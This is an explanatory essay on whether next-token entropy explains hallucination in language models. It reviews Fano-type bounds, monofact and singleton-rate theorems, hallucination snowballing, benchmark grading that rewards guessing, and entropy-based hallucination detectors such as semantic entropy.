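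Over many questions, accuracy probably falls as temperature rises, because a decent model's top answer is right more often than any of its others. *Shakespearean Sparks* (2025) reports that creativity and hallucination increased roughly in proportion with temperature. That is evidence about how temperature affects particular models, but it doesn't establish that accuracy and creativity must always trade off against each other. Further training could plausibly improve both.

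The same section of *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that improvisation requires hallucination, since a model confined to its training distribution would produce no hallucinations and nothing new. Both parts of this argument seem wrong. Elsewhere the paper estimates that 2–3% of claims in common web scrapes are demonstrably false, so a model confined to such text would still repeat falsehoods. New text can also be true. For example, a correct sum of two large numbers that nobody has added before would be both new and accurate.

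The paper's proofs that hallucination is inevitable don't use entropy. The main one treats each model as a function that returns one output for each input. It lists all the models and all the inputs, then defines a "truth" that differs from the first model's answer on the first input, the second model's answer on the second input, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong on at least one input. These models have no randomness, so the result would hold even if every entropy were zero.

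*Beyond the Black Box* (2024) presents its theorem as showing that entropy falls as a prompt gets closer to the right answer, but the proof doesn't depend on which token is right. It correctly shows that moving a little probability from a less likely token to a more likely one lowers the entropy. This holds even when the more likely token is a common mistake.

### What Fano's inequality guarantees

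There is a valid theorem near here. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns an entropy into a minimum chance that a sampled token is not the top one. Let e be that chance. By the chain rule, the entropy of the token is the entropy of *whether* it is the top token, plus e times the entropy of *which* other token it is. There are only V − 1 other tokens, so the latter entropy is at most log(V − 1). This gives

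H ≤ h(e) + e · log(V − 1), where h(e) = −e log e − (1 − e) log(1 − e)

Solving for the smallest e that satisfies the inequality, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, gives:

| Entropy (nats) | Minimum chance of a non-top token |
|---|---|
| 0.0043 | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 6.6% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 4.8 | 36% |

The guarantee is weak because a little probability spread over a huge vocabulary contributes a lot of entropy. At 1 nat, the chance of sampling a token other than the most likely one could be anywhere from 6.6% to about 57%. A logit range of 20 guarantees only 0.0043 nats, which corresponds to the one-in-4,850 chance from the previous section.

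Information theorists normally use Fano's inequality for a different purpose. Somebody has to guess a hidden quantity, and H is the uncertainty that remains about that quantity once they have seen the evidence. In that setting e is the probability that the best guess is wrong. When H is the entropy of the model's own distribution, e is only the probability of drawing something other than the top token. The two readings agree if the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often its answers are true, but calibration is an extra premise. (The error bounds of Kalai and colleagues, which also bring in calibration, rest on how hard it is to classify statements as valid or invalid, and an entropy floor plays no part in them.)

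Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proves a bound of the Fano type that does concern failure:

1 − F ≥ (H(Y) − log 2N) / (L log V) − R*

F is the probability that the model's output is acceptable. Y is the reference answer, L is its length in tokens, and N is the largest number of reference answers that one output could satisfy. R* is the fraction of the uncertainty about Y that the prompt removes.

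Suppose the task is to state the results of ten fair coin flips that nobody has revealed, with one token per flip. Then R* is zero and N is 1. If the vocabulary has only two tokens, the bound gives a failure rate of at least 90%, while the true rate is 99.9%. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it drops to about 5%. For a single flip with the two-token vocabulary, the bound is zero, although any guesser would be wrong half the time. The bound is therefore loose, and Majumdar acknowledges that it is uninformative for nearly deterministic tasks.

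More importantly, H(Y) is the entropy of the task, and the model's own entropy doesn't appear in the formula. Changing the model's entropy therefore can't create or remove this kind of error. A model that always answers "heads" when asked to predict a coin flip has no randomness, but it will still get some flips wrong. In arithmetic, where the prompt fixes the answer, R* is 1 and the bound doesn't require any failures, however random the model is.

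Majumdar places factual questions in between, because the prompt may lack information that a database could supply. One could object that a composer's name determines the birth year, so a model that learned the year in training already has the information it needs. Whether the remaining uncertainty comes from the task or the model depends on whether learned facts count as part of the input.

### The same entropy with true and false answers

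Here are four made-up distributions that show what entropy leaves open:

| Entropy (nats) | Question | Model's distribution | False samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.08 | Name a prime number below 20 | 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19, each 12.5% | 0% |
| 2.08 | When was the composer born? (In fact, 1908) | The eight years from 1910 to 1917, each 12.5% | 100% |
| 0.056 | What is the capital of France? | Paris 99%, Lyon 1% | 1% |
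| 0.056 | What is the capital of Australia? | Sydney 99%, Canberra 1% | 99% |

In the prime-number case, seven out of eight samples differ from whichever token we treat as the top one, and all are correct. In ordinary prose, the non-top token is often a synonym. In the Australian case, the non-top token is the right answer, so the model gives it only through sampling.

Whether the first row counts against the model depends on the definition of hallucination. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) adds up the probability of every output outside a *set* of correct answers, which gives zero for the primes. The blog post *hallucination scaling law* assumes a single correct token and counts everything else, which would give 87.5% for the primes even though the model never says anything false. The post intends its definition for questions with one unambiguous answer, where it is reasonable.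 But with finite logits, no single token can have a probability of 1, so the definition almost immediately implies a floor on hallucination.

The post also derives a lower bound on the average hallucination rate, and that bound isn't fixed either. It is near one half when training data is sparse and shrinks roughly exponentially towards zero as the data gets denser or the temperature gets lower. The average weights every possible string of tokens equally, and nearly all of these strings are nonsense that nobody would type.

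Even a large entropy floor does not imply that a model will fabricate. If a base model's distribution equals the true distribution of valid text, its hallucination error is zero (MIT lecture notes, 2026). Its entropy could still be very high, because there are many true things to write.

*REAL Sampling* tries to separate harmless entropy from harmful entropy. For one of its theorems, it splits the next-token distribution into a factual part, which it equates with the output of an infinitely large model, and a hallucinated part that a sampling method should cut off. This split depends on the premise that an infinitely large model would be factual, but such a model would still repeat the errors in its sources, as the case of the disagreeing web pages showed.

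In practice, models also give false answers with low entropy. *Beyond the Black Box* inserted a Federal Reserve chairman with a randomly chosen name, Ramesh K Sitaraman, into a news story about falling markets. Llama-3 continued the story with Sitaraman declining to comment, and gave the name a high probability. Sebastian Farquhar, who helped develop a detection method based on semantic entropy, says in *Shining a Light on AI Hallucinations* (Communications of the ACM) that the method doesn't work for errors that a model repeats consistently.

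### Small risks over a long answer

Even if the argument fails for a single token, it might hold for longer answers because small error rates add up. If each token independently has a 0.1% chance of being an error, the chance of at least one error in 500 tokens is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) describes a version in which a 1% error rate leaves only 37% of 100-token answers correct. The paper links this version to the computer scientist Yann LeCun and rejects the argument.

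The usual objection is that errors aren't independent. They aren't, but one can write the calculation without independence:

P(no error) = (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) … (1 − εₙ)

Here εₜ is the probability that token t introduces an error when everything before it is sound. With this definition, the formula is exact. The 39% figure also assumes that ε is 0.1% at every token, which is questionable. The next token after "Federal" may be close to certain, and only a few tokens in a sentence settle a claim.

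*Beyond Exponential Decay* instead supposes that an answer has k key tokens with a high error rate and that the others are nearly safe. This unevenness alone makes little difference. With 10 key tokens at 5% each and no risk elsewhere, the average error rate over 500 tokens is 0.1%, and the chance of at least one error is about 40%, as it would be with a constant 0.1% rate. The difference comes from the paper's further claim that k grows more slowly than the answer's length. If a 1,000-token answer has 12 key tokens, the chance of an error is 46%, compared with 63% at the constant rate. This slower growth seems plausible for an essay that elaborates one point, but it seems wrong for a list of birth dates, where every new entry adds a key token.

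The entropy floor gives a minimum rate of non-top tokens, not a value for ε. At a logit range of 20, a 500-token answer would contain at least one non-top token about 10% of the time, even if the entropy were at its minimum throughout. Real models have far higher entropy. The instruction-tuned Llama-3-70B that Yang and colleagues measured had 1.28 effective choices per token, which by Fano's inequality implies that on average at least 1.4% of its sampled tokens, or about seven in 500, were not the top one. Most of these presumably affect only the wording, since the model would hardly be usable if each were a factual error.

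Majumdar treats long answers more carefully, not counting paraphrases as errors as long as the text so far keeps the same meaning as the reference. If every step that starts from acceptable text has at least an ε chance of making it unacceptable, the probability of an acceptable answer falls at least as fast as e^(−εL), where L is the number of steps. But Majumdar assumes that extending two texts never brings them closer together, so later tokens can't undo an earlier mistake.

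That assumption excludes self-correction. A model can write "that is wrong, let me redo it" and arrive at a true answer, and *Beyond Exponential Decay* calls such corrections routine. The false sentence is still part of the answer, so whether the answer failed depends on whether one grades every sentence or only the conclusion. *Corrector Sampling in Language Models* (Gat, Shaul and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets the model revisit a window of recent text and replace tokens in it, so an error need not remain.

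### When one error leads to another

Dependence can also make things worse. During pretraining a model sees text that people wrote, but when it generates, it continues from its own output. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measured an excess of errors that grew with the length of the generated text. It also found that entropy rate tracked the average error per step almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.9997, and argued that such averages miss the accumulation. (An error there means a departure from the text the model should imitate, which need not be a false statement.)

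*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* gives a formula in which an early error raises the probability of a later one by at least the KL divergence between the model's distribution and the data's. It gives no proof, and the formula can't hold in general, because a KL divergence has no upper limit and a probability can't exceed 1.

Zhang, Press and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on the subject in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). They wrote 1,500 yes/no questions that are hard to answer in one step, asking whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. ChatGPT and GPT-4 opened with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. When that answer was wrong, the models went on to justify it. GPT-4, for example, said that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745,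 but 13 × 745 is 9685.

Zhang and colleagues then asked the same model about each false claim from these justifications in a new session. GPT-4 recognized 87% of its false claims as wrong, and ChatGPT recognized 67%. So a lack of knowledge does not explain most of these false claims. The model had already written "No" and continued with text that fit that answer.

The experiment used greedy decoding, so no random draw caused the first error or the later ones. GPT-4 answered only 16.6% of the questions correctly, where random guessing would have scored about 50%. Within each set of questions the correct answer was always the same, so a score that low indicates that the model strongly favoured the wrong word. Error rates remained similarly high at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9. If the two possible first words had been almost equally likely, sampling would have moved the error rates towards 50%.

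The scores are dated. They come from two 2023 models and from questions chosen to trip them up. Even with those models, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, so that the reasoning came before the verdict, eliminated the errors on senators and reduced the error rate to 10% or less on primes and 30% or less on flights. Snowballing still occurred in about 95% of the cases that GPT-4 got wrong, but it now began with a false step in the reasoning instead of a false "No".

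Later work has concentrated on how the first error affects later tokens. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) scores the first hallucinated token separately from those that follow it. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes snowballing to a strengthened association, in which a false premise or a repeated wrong answer in the text makes the false continuation more probable. In one of its examples, a mention of "Lion King" makes the model more likely to produce "Elton John".

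Cao and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite mechanism, in which an odd token leads to unfamiliar text and the later distributions spread out. Both mechanisms could occur in different answers. Where the association account applies, an early error can concentrate probability on the next false claim, so entropy falls as the text gets worse.

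## Why is a model uncertain about facts, and must it then guess?

A model is uncertain about many facts because its training text never contained them and no pattern in the text lets it work them out. It guesses in those cases for two reasons that don't depend on softmax: it is pretrained to imitate text in which people state facts, and most tests give no credit for "I don't know".

Softmax guarantees only that the chance of a falsehood is above zero. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) examine how large that chance has to be.

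### Facts that appear only once

Their theory covers arbitrary facts, meaning those that no rule can predict. A model can learn from other examples that 572 is less than 120,523. But nothing implies that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday (their example), so a model can learn this only from a document that mentions it. They call a plausible statement of this kind a factoid, whether true or false.

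The setting is deliberately favorable to the model. The training data are n documents drawn independently from a fixed source. Each document contains at most one factoid, and every factoid is true. The model then writes documents without a prompt.

The first step is to estimate the missing mass, which is the chance that the next document from the source would state a fact that none of the n training documents stated. Nobody can observe this chance directly, but the Good–Turing estimate approximates it as the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by n. Kalai and Vempala call facts that appear only once monofacts.

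The estimate works because any training document can be treated as the next one. If we set one document aside, its fact is new to the remaining documents exactly when it is a monofact. If a document contains fact i with probability qᵢ, the expected share of monofacts among n documents is Σᵢ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is also the expected missing mass after n − 1 documents.

The other condition is calibration, which here means that factoids the model generates with probability z each must appear in the source with an average frequency of z. The model's probabilities for individual factoids can be wrong as long as the averages match.

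With M for the share of monofacts, the argument runs as follows:

1. Facts missing from the training data make up about M of what the source produces.
2. A calibrated model must therefore put at least about M of its probability on factoids it has not seen. If it put less there, the facts it had seen would get more than their share.
3. Nothing in the training data separates the true unseen factoids from the false ones.
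4. The false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of this probability falls on falsehoods.

The precise bound holds with probability at least 1 − η:

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/η − √(6 log(6/η)/n)

Here e^(−s) is an upper limit on the ratio of true factoids to false ones. At 99% confidence (η = 0.01), the last two terms are 300e^(−s) and about 6.2/√n. Both are tiny for reports of people's lunches, because there are many plausible false combinations of person, day, food and place. If half the reports appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should invent about half the lunches it describes.

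In general, the minimum hallucination rate cannot be much higher than this. Kalai and Vempala describe an algorithm that memorizes the training facts and assigns a total probability of M to random unseen factoids. It is nearly calibrated, and it hallucinates at a rate of at most M.

The rate also depends on the kind of fact. References to books and articles usually appear many times on the web, so M should be small for them. Something else must explain the invented references that language models are notorious for, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity. They also see no statistical reason for errors in arithmetic.

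The model's entropy does not appear in the bound. A calibrated model spreads probability over many unseen factoids, which raises its entropy, but the missing facts cause both the spread and the falsehoods.

### From generating statements to classifying them

Kalai and colleagues generalized this result in 2025 by comparing generation with a simpler task, answering the question "Is it valid?" Half of the test statements are true ones drawn from the training distribution, and half are falsehoods drawn uniformly from a set E of plausible errors. Any language model can serve as the classifier. It labels a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. If V is the set of valid statements, then

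generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

δ measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways the classifier can be wrong. A falsehood it accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates that falsehood with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. The classifier can also reject true statements. Suppose the rejected ones make up 30% of the training distribution, and therefore 15% of the test. If δ is small, the model must put about 30% of its probability on statements below the threshold. The true ones among them account for at most |V|/|E| in total, since each has probability at most 1/|E|, so most of that 30% goes to errors.

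Pretraining tends to make δ small. If we multiply the probability of every statement above the threshold by a factor s, then rescale so that the total is 1 again, the slope of the log loss at s = 1 has magnitude δ. If δ were large, a small change in s would lower the loss, so a model that has reached a minimum should have little miscalibration of this kind. The reasoning is about whole statements, so it would also apply to a model that didn't write one token at a time.

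For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues add prompts and the option of answering "I don't know". A singleton is a prompt that the training data answer exactly once. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 log N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any prompt has, or 364 for birthdays. They also give a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most sr − sr/(|E| + 1) + 13/√N when all prompts have the same number of wrong answers.

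In their summary, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The correction terms show how much data it takes before this is accurate. For a calibrated model and a singleton rate of 20%:

| Training examples | Deduction for sample size | Guaranteed minimum error rate | Rate the algorithm stays below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90 points | none | 33% |
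| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% | 21.3% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% | 20.1% |

The earlier bound was much weaker for birthdays. With 364 wrong dates for every right one, its term 300e^(−s) is 0.82, so at 99% confidence it would be informative only if M were above 82%. The corresponding term in the new bound is 2/364, about half a percentage point.

The singleton rate is a share of mentions, not of people. If 80 of 100 birthday mentions concern two celebrities and the other 20 concern 20 people mentioned once each, the singleton rate is 20%, although 20 of the 22 people appear only once. The predicted errors need not involve those 20 people. The algorithm of Kalai and colleagues memorizes every birthday it has seen and errs only on people it has never seen. The singleton rate estimates how often such people will come up. A real model may also fail to memorize a fact it has seen once,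 which would add to the errors.

Some errors don't come from missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, although the word was in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to a poor model for the task, since DeepSeek-R1, which first spells the word out in its reasoning, counts letters reliably.

Their simplest example is a trigram model, an old type that predicts each word from the two before it. It has to complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Its only context is "out of", so it must treat the two sentences alike and will be wrong at least half the time. Always picking "her mind" would do no better than tossing a coin, so removing the model's entropy would not help.

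### The birthday of a stranger

Take a model that has no information about someone's birthday. If we ignore leap years and treat all dates as equally likely, it has three simple options:

| Response | Entropy (nats) | False answers | Average score, 1 point if right | Average score, with 1 point off if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random date | 5.9 | 99.73% | 0.0027 | −0.99 |
| Always 1 January | 0 | 99.73% | 0.0027 | −0.99 |
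| "I don't know" | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

A randomly guessed birthday is right 0.27% of the time. A model that always answers 1 January has no entropy in its answers, but its error rate over many people is the same. DeepSeek-V3 would have given the same wrong date for Kalai three times instead of three different ones. Answering "I don't know" removes both the variation and the false answers. A model that could narrow the date down to a season could also say "sometime in autumn" and be right.

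However, a calibrated base model will not always abstain when it lacks the date. In the arbitrary-facts setting, the training text contains "I don't know" with some fixed probability for each prompt. The calibrated algorithm reproduces that probability, so it abstains as often as the writers did. Obituary writers normally know the date of birth, so a model that imitates obituaries will supply one even when it lacks the correct date.

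The model that always answers 1 January is badly miscalibrated, since only about 0.3% of people have that birthday. It still makes as many errors as the model that guesses at random. Giving up calibration makes a lower error rate possible but doesn't guarantee one.

### Testing the rate with controlled data

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested these relationships on data whose monofact rate they could control. They drew the number of times each fact was repeated from a Pareto distribution, in which a few facts appear very often and most appear rarely. Changing the shape of that distribution changed the share of facts that appeared exactly once in the training sample.

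Their first models were bigram models, which predict each item from the one before. The facts came from the film database IMDb and had six fields: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. Each model trained on 10,000 facts and generated 10,000 statements. As the monofact rate went from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

The theory alone would suggest 100% at the top end for a calibrated model. Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration grew with the monofact rate, which could explain the difference. They didn't test the bound as an exact formula because the coefficients varied widely between models and datasets. Like the trigram model above, a bigram model also has a weakness of its own. It chooses a year from the genre alone, so it can easily combine a real film with the wrong year. Models with longer memories hallucinated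 less on these facts.

Miao and Kearns then deliberately raised miscalibration by counting some training examples twice. Doing this to 312 of the 5,000 examples cut hallucination by half in some cases. Counting every example twice had no effect, because doubling every count leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The second set of experiments used neural networks, but small and old ones (two sizes of Google's T5 and two of GPT-2). Miao and Kearns fine-tuned them on 10,000 invented biographies, each with a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. The monofact rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. The models learned faster and produced fewer false biographies when the rate was lower.

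At a monofact rate of about 28%, the smallest T5 model hallucinated roughly 40% less after the researchers repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in training. Its accuracy when prompted for particular facts stayed about the same, whereas without the repetition it kept improving slowly.

The 40% figure probably doesn't apply to current chatbots. T5 has a separate component for reading its input, while GPT-2, like most chat models, just continues the text. In both GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by only 8–10%. Repeating examples both early and late made no difference in any of the models.

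Miao and Kearns think repetition works by shifting probability towards facts the model has learned well, so that it draws less often from the uncertain tail. That seems plausible, but it would mean that the model writes fewer false biographies partly by reproducing more of the biographies it has already seen. They warn that the model might bring up the repeated facts too often.

### Can a model avoid hallucination by giving up calibration?

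Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, argue that innovation makes hallucination unavoidable even when calibration isn't required. They define innovation as the total probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. In Kalai and Vempala's framework every training statement is true, so a model can't hallucinate without innovating. Das and Srivastava prove that the converse, that a model can't innovate without hallucinating, nearly holds.

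Let K be the largest possible number of true statements, and |U| the number of statements, true or false, that the model did not see in training. If nothing distinguishes true unseen statements from false ones, any unseen statement is true with probability at most K/|U|. A model that produces an unseen statement therefore hallucinates with probability at least 1 − K/|U|.

Softmax already makes every model innovate slightly, so the bounds on the rate are more useful. With probability at least 1 − η,

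hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(η|U|))

If there are at most 1,000 true statements and a million unseen ones, there is a 99% probability that at least 90% of the innovation falls on false statements.

A second bound holds with the higher probability 1 − K/|U|, but guarantees only 1/(K + 1) of the innovation rate. The proof has two cases. If the model spreads its probability over many unseen statements, at most K of them can be true, and the others receive at least the guaranteed share. If it concentrates its probability on one statement, that statement is almost certainly false. Like the 1 January answer, this second case has low entropy but no better accuracy.

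The conclusion that only a model that never innovates can avoid hallucination assumes that unseen truths look just like unseen falsehoods. That assumption fails for arithmetic, where truths follow rules. The framework also defines truth by the training source, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia would not contain, even if the statement is true.

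Das and Srivastava tried a looser setting with simple word-prediction models trained on 2,350 short customer reviews. One human judge and four language models decided whether each generated text could be a review, and for each judge the share of texts that failed closely tracked the innovation rate. This is weak evidence about false claims, because the judges were checking whether a text read like a review, and a readable review of a meal that never happened would pass.

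### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several arguments that fabrication is inevitable don't involve randomness or missing facts. The diagonal proof in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, for example, shows that every model on its list answers at least one input wrongly. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* argues, however, that such inputs may almost never come up.

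That reply is weaker against Kalai and Vempala because their bound is already a rate over the kind of text the source produces. More data can lower the rate by leaving fewer facts unseen, but perhaps it does so only slowly. Kalai and Vempala note that in many heavy-tailed distributions, a constant fraction of items appears exactly once, even as the dataset grows.

Kalai and colleagues deny that every language model must hallucinate. They describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only what it can with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Under the diagonal proof, this system would still fail, because "I don't know" is not the true answer to the chosen question. So part of the dispute is whether abstaining is an error. Abstaining doesn't help the user, but it isn't fabrication, because it states nothing false.

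They head this passage "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", which is slightly too strong even for base models. They acknowledge that a base model makes no errors if it always says "I don't know", copies out random documents from an error-free corpus, or matches the true distribution exactly. The first two model language badly, and the third would need an impractical amount of data. They prove that a calibrated model must make errors when its training data leave many facts undetermined. Later training can make a model less calibrated, as reinforcement learning did with GPT-4.

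Other theoretical work that Kalai and colleagues cite finds that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output. The database with a calculator fails in the second way. It is always right, but it can't discuss anything outside its database, so few people would want it as a general assistant.

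### Why tests reward guessing

Even if developers can train models to abstain, models often guess, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to how tests score answers. When a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, any answer with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 out of 100 questions. One abstains on the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets 4 right. On a leaderboard that counts only correct answers, the guesser scores 64 and ranks above the one that abstains, which scores 60, despite giving 36 false answers.

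Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten prominent benchmarks use this kind of grading and give no credit for abstaining. The nine include MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which are multiple-choice exams, and SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's changes to software pass a set of tests. The exception, WildBench, uses a graded rubric, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

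Their remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability q of being right, the expected score is

q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when q is greater than t. A target of 50% takes off 1 point for an error, and a target of 90% takes off 9. (For 75% the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

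In the composer example, if the 70% on 1912 is an accurate estimate, answering "1912" has an expected score of 0.4 at a target of 50%, so the model should answer. At a target of 75%, the expected score is −0.2, so it should abstain. Raising the target changes the rule for turning the distribution over years into an answer, but not the distribution itself or its entropy of 0.85 nats. Of the two imaginary models above, the honest one would score 60 points at a target of 50%, and the other would score 28.

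Some exams deduct points for wrong answers, as India's JEE does and the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues want the confidence target written into each question, because people will otherwise disagree about how cautious a model should be. They also want it included in mainstream benchmarks, since a separate hallucination test will have little effect if the well-known benchmarks all reward guessing.

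The arithmetic of the incentive is hard to dispute, but it is much less certain that the incentive explains most of the hallucination in deployed models. Kalai and colleagues report no experiment in which changing the grading changed how a model was trained. Developers don't have to train on leaderboard scores, and the paper lists several post-training methods that have reduced hallucinations. A model must also be able to tell which of its answers are doubtful.

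### Falsehoods that look like facts

A model with limited memory may be unable to tell facts from plausible falsehoods. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study a model that has seen every fact it will need. Its only task is to rate, from 0 to 1, its confidence that each plausible statement is one of those facts. Because it has already seen them all, it would make no errors with enough memory.

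The facts are random, like phone numbers, and are a vanishingly small share of all plausible statements. Guo and Li prove that the memory needed per fact, in bits, is the smallest value of

KL(μ_K ‖ μ_N)

that the permitted error rates allow. Here μ_K is the distribution of confidence scores over facts, μ_N is the distribution over falsehoods, and the logarithm in the KL divergence has base 2. Memory is what it takes to make the scores of facts look different from the scores of falsehoods.

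Suppose the model accepts every fact and accepts each falsehood with probability ε. The formula then gives log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. With 10 bits per fact, the model accepts one falsehood in 1,024. If there are a million plausible falsehoods for every fact, it accepts nearly a thousand of them per fact. Reducing that to about one would take 20 bits per fact.

Guo and Li show that under log loss, the best strategy for a model short of memory is to give high confidence to all facts, zero to most falsehoods, and *the same confidence as the facts* to the remaining falsehoods. Forgetting some facts or becoming less confident about everything would be a worse strategy. The result is roughly like checking guests against a list that records only their initials. Every guest gets in, but so does any stranger whose initials match, because the list has no information that separates them.

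Raising the confidence needed for an answer would not help here, because it would reject the facts and the accepted falsehoods together. The model would have to store fewer facts in more detail. If it rejects a fraction f of the facts, the memory per fact becomes

(1 − f) log₂((1 − f)/ε) + f log₂(f/(1 − ε))

A model with the same 10 bits per fact can lower ε to about one in 4 million by rejecting half of the facts. It would then accept roughly one falsehood for every four facts on the list, instead of nearly a thousand per fact, but it would refuse half the questions it could have answered.

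The theorem concerns an ideal judge of statements, not the entropy of a next-token distribution, but Guo and Li saw the same tendency in small transformers trained on random strings and in pretrained models fine-tuned on real ISBNs, the identification numbers of books. This could also help explain the invented references, which Kalai and Vempala had attributed to limited capacity. Current models have billions of parameters, but Guo and Li argue that the memory available for any one family of random facts may be far smaller, because the model also needs space for language and reasoning.

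An external database relaxes the limit, since the facts no longer have to fit inside the model, but it doesn't remove the incentive to guess. When a search finds nothing, a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still favors making up an answer.

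## How well does entropy predict hallucination in experiments?

If residual entropy causes fabrication, a model's entropy should tend to be higher when it fabricates than when it answers correctly. Entropy is usually higher for fabrications, but on many question sets the difference is modest, and models give some false answers with very low entropy. Most of the evidence comes from research on hallucination detectors, programs that flag answers likely to be false.

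### How to score a detector

Researchers usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen false answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance, and a score of 1 means that every false answer has higher entropy than every correct one.

Suppose three false answers have entropies of 1.9, 1.1 and 0.2 nats, and two correct answers have entropies of 0.8 and 0.1. The false answer has the higher entropy in five of the six possible pairs of a false and a correct answer, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

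The AUROC depends only on how the detector ranks the answers, so it doesn't measure what share of the flagged answers are false. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.7 and its scores follow bell curves of equal width for false and correct answers, a threshold that catches half of the false answers will also flag about 23% of the correct ones. If 27% of all answers are false, 45% of the flagged answers are false. If 4% of all answers are false, that share drops to 8%.

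### When varied answers are all correct

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran an early test in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They started from the hypothesis that hallucinations are diverse. A model that can answer a question correctly should keep giving the same answer, while a model that can't should give many different ones, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday.

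They drew 200 answers to each question at temperature 1 and averaged the total surprisal of the answers:

H(A | Q) ≈ (1/200) · Σₖ −log p(Aₖ | Q)

On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Kadavath and colleagues' largest model (52 billion parameters) had a lower average entropy on the questions it got right. But on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, the AUROC for entropy fell as the models grew, because larger models solved harder problems and often wrote several different programs that all worked. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that answer entropy is not a robust sign of whether a model knows the answer, especially as models get larger.

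Answer length may also have distorted the measure. The formula adds up surprisal over all the tokens in an answer, so longer answers tend to have higher entropy. In a related test on single answers, Kadavath and colleagues averaged over tokens instead, because harder programming problems need longer solutions. Summed entropy may therefore predict errors partly because harder questions lead to both longer answers and more errors.

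A different approach, asking the model for the probability that a proposed answer was true, had encouraging results. Larger models were better at this, and showing a model several of its own sampled answers first improved its judgment.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Semantic entropy fixes part of the problem with varied answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues published a study of it in *Nature* in 2024. The calculation has four steps:

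1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Typically, another language model checks whether each of two answers implies the other.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group. (A discrete version uses the share of samples in each group, so it doesn't need the model's probabilities.)
4. Calculate the entropy over the groups.

Suppose a model answers the question about the composer ten times, in ten different wordings. Seven answers give 1912, two give 1921 and one gives 1917. If each wording counts as a separate outcome, the entropy is 2.30 nats. Grouping the answers by year gives 0.80 nats, close to the 0.85 nats of the model's actual distribution over years.

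Grouping answers by meaning removes differences in wording but not in substance. If a model is asked for a prime below 20 and is equally likely to give any of the eight, the entropy is still 2.08 nats after grouping, although every answer is correct. If ten answers all name Sydney as the capital of Australia, their semantic entropy is zero, so the method misses the error.

### Detecting errors from a single answer

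Measuring semantic entropy requires generating several answers to every question, which takes a lot of compute. Newer methods use the token entropies within one answer. The simplest method averages them. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo, 2025) calls this average the Entropy Production Rate.

Commercial services often reveal the probabilities of only the top 20 tokens or fewer, so Moslonka and colleagues calculated the entropy from the top 15. This loses very little, because across 180,000 tokens from the 24-billion-parameter Mistral-Small, the median combined probability of all candidates ranked below the top ten was less than 0.01%.

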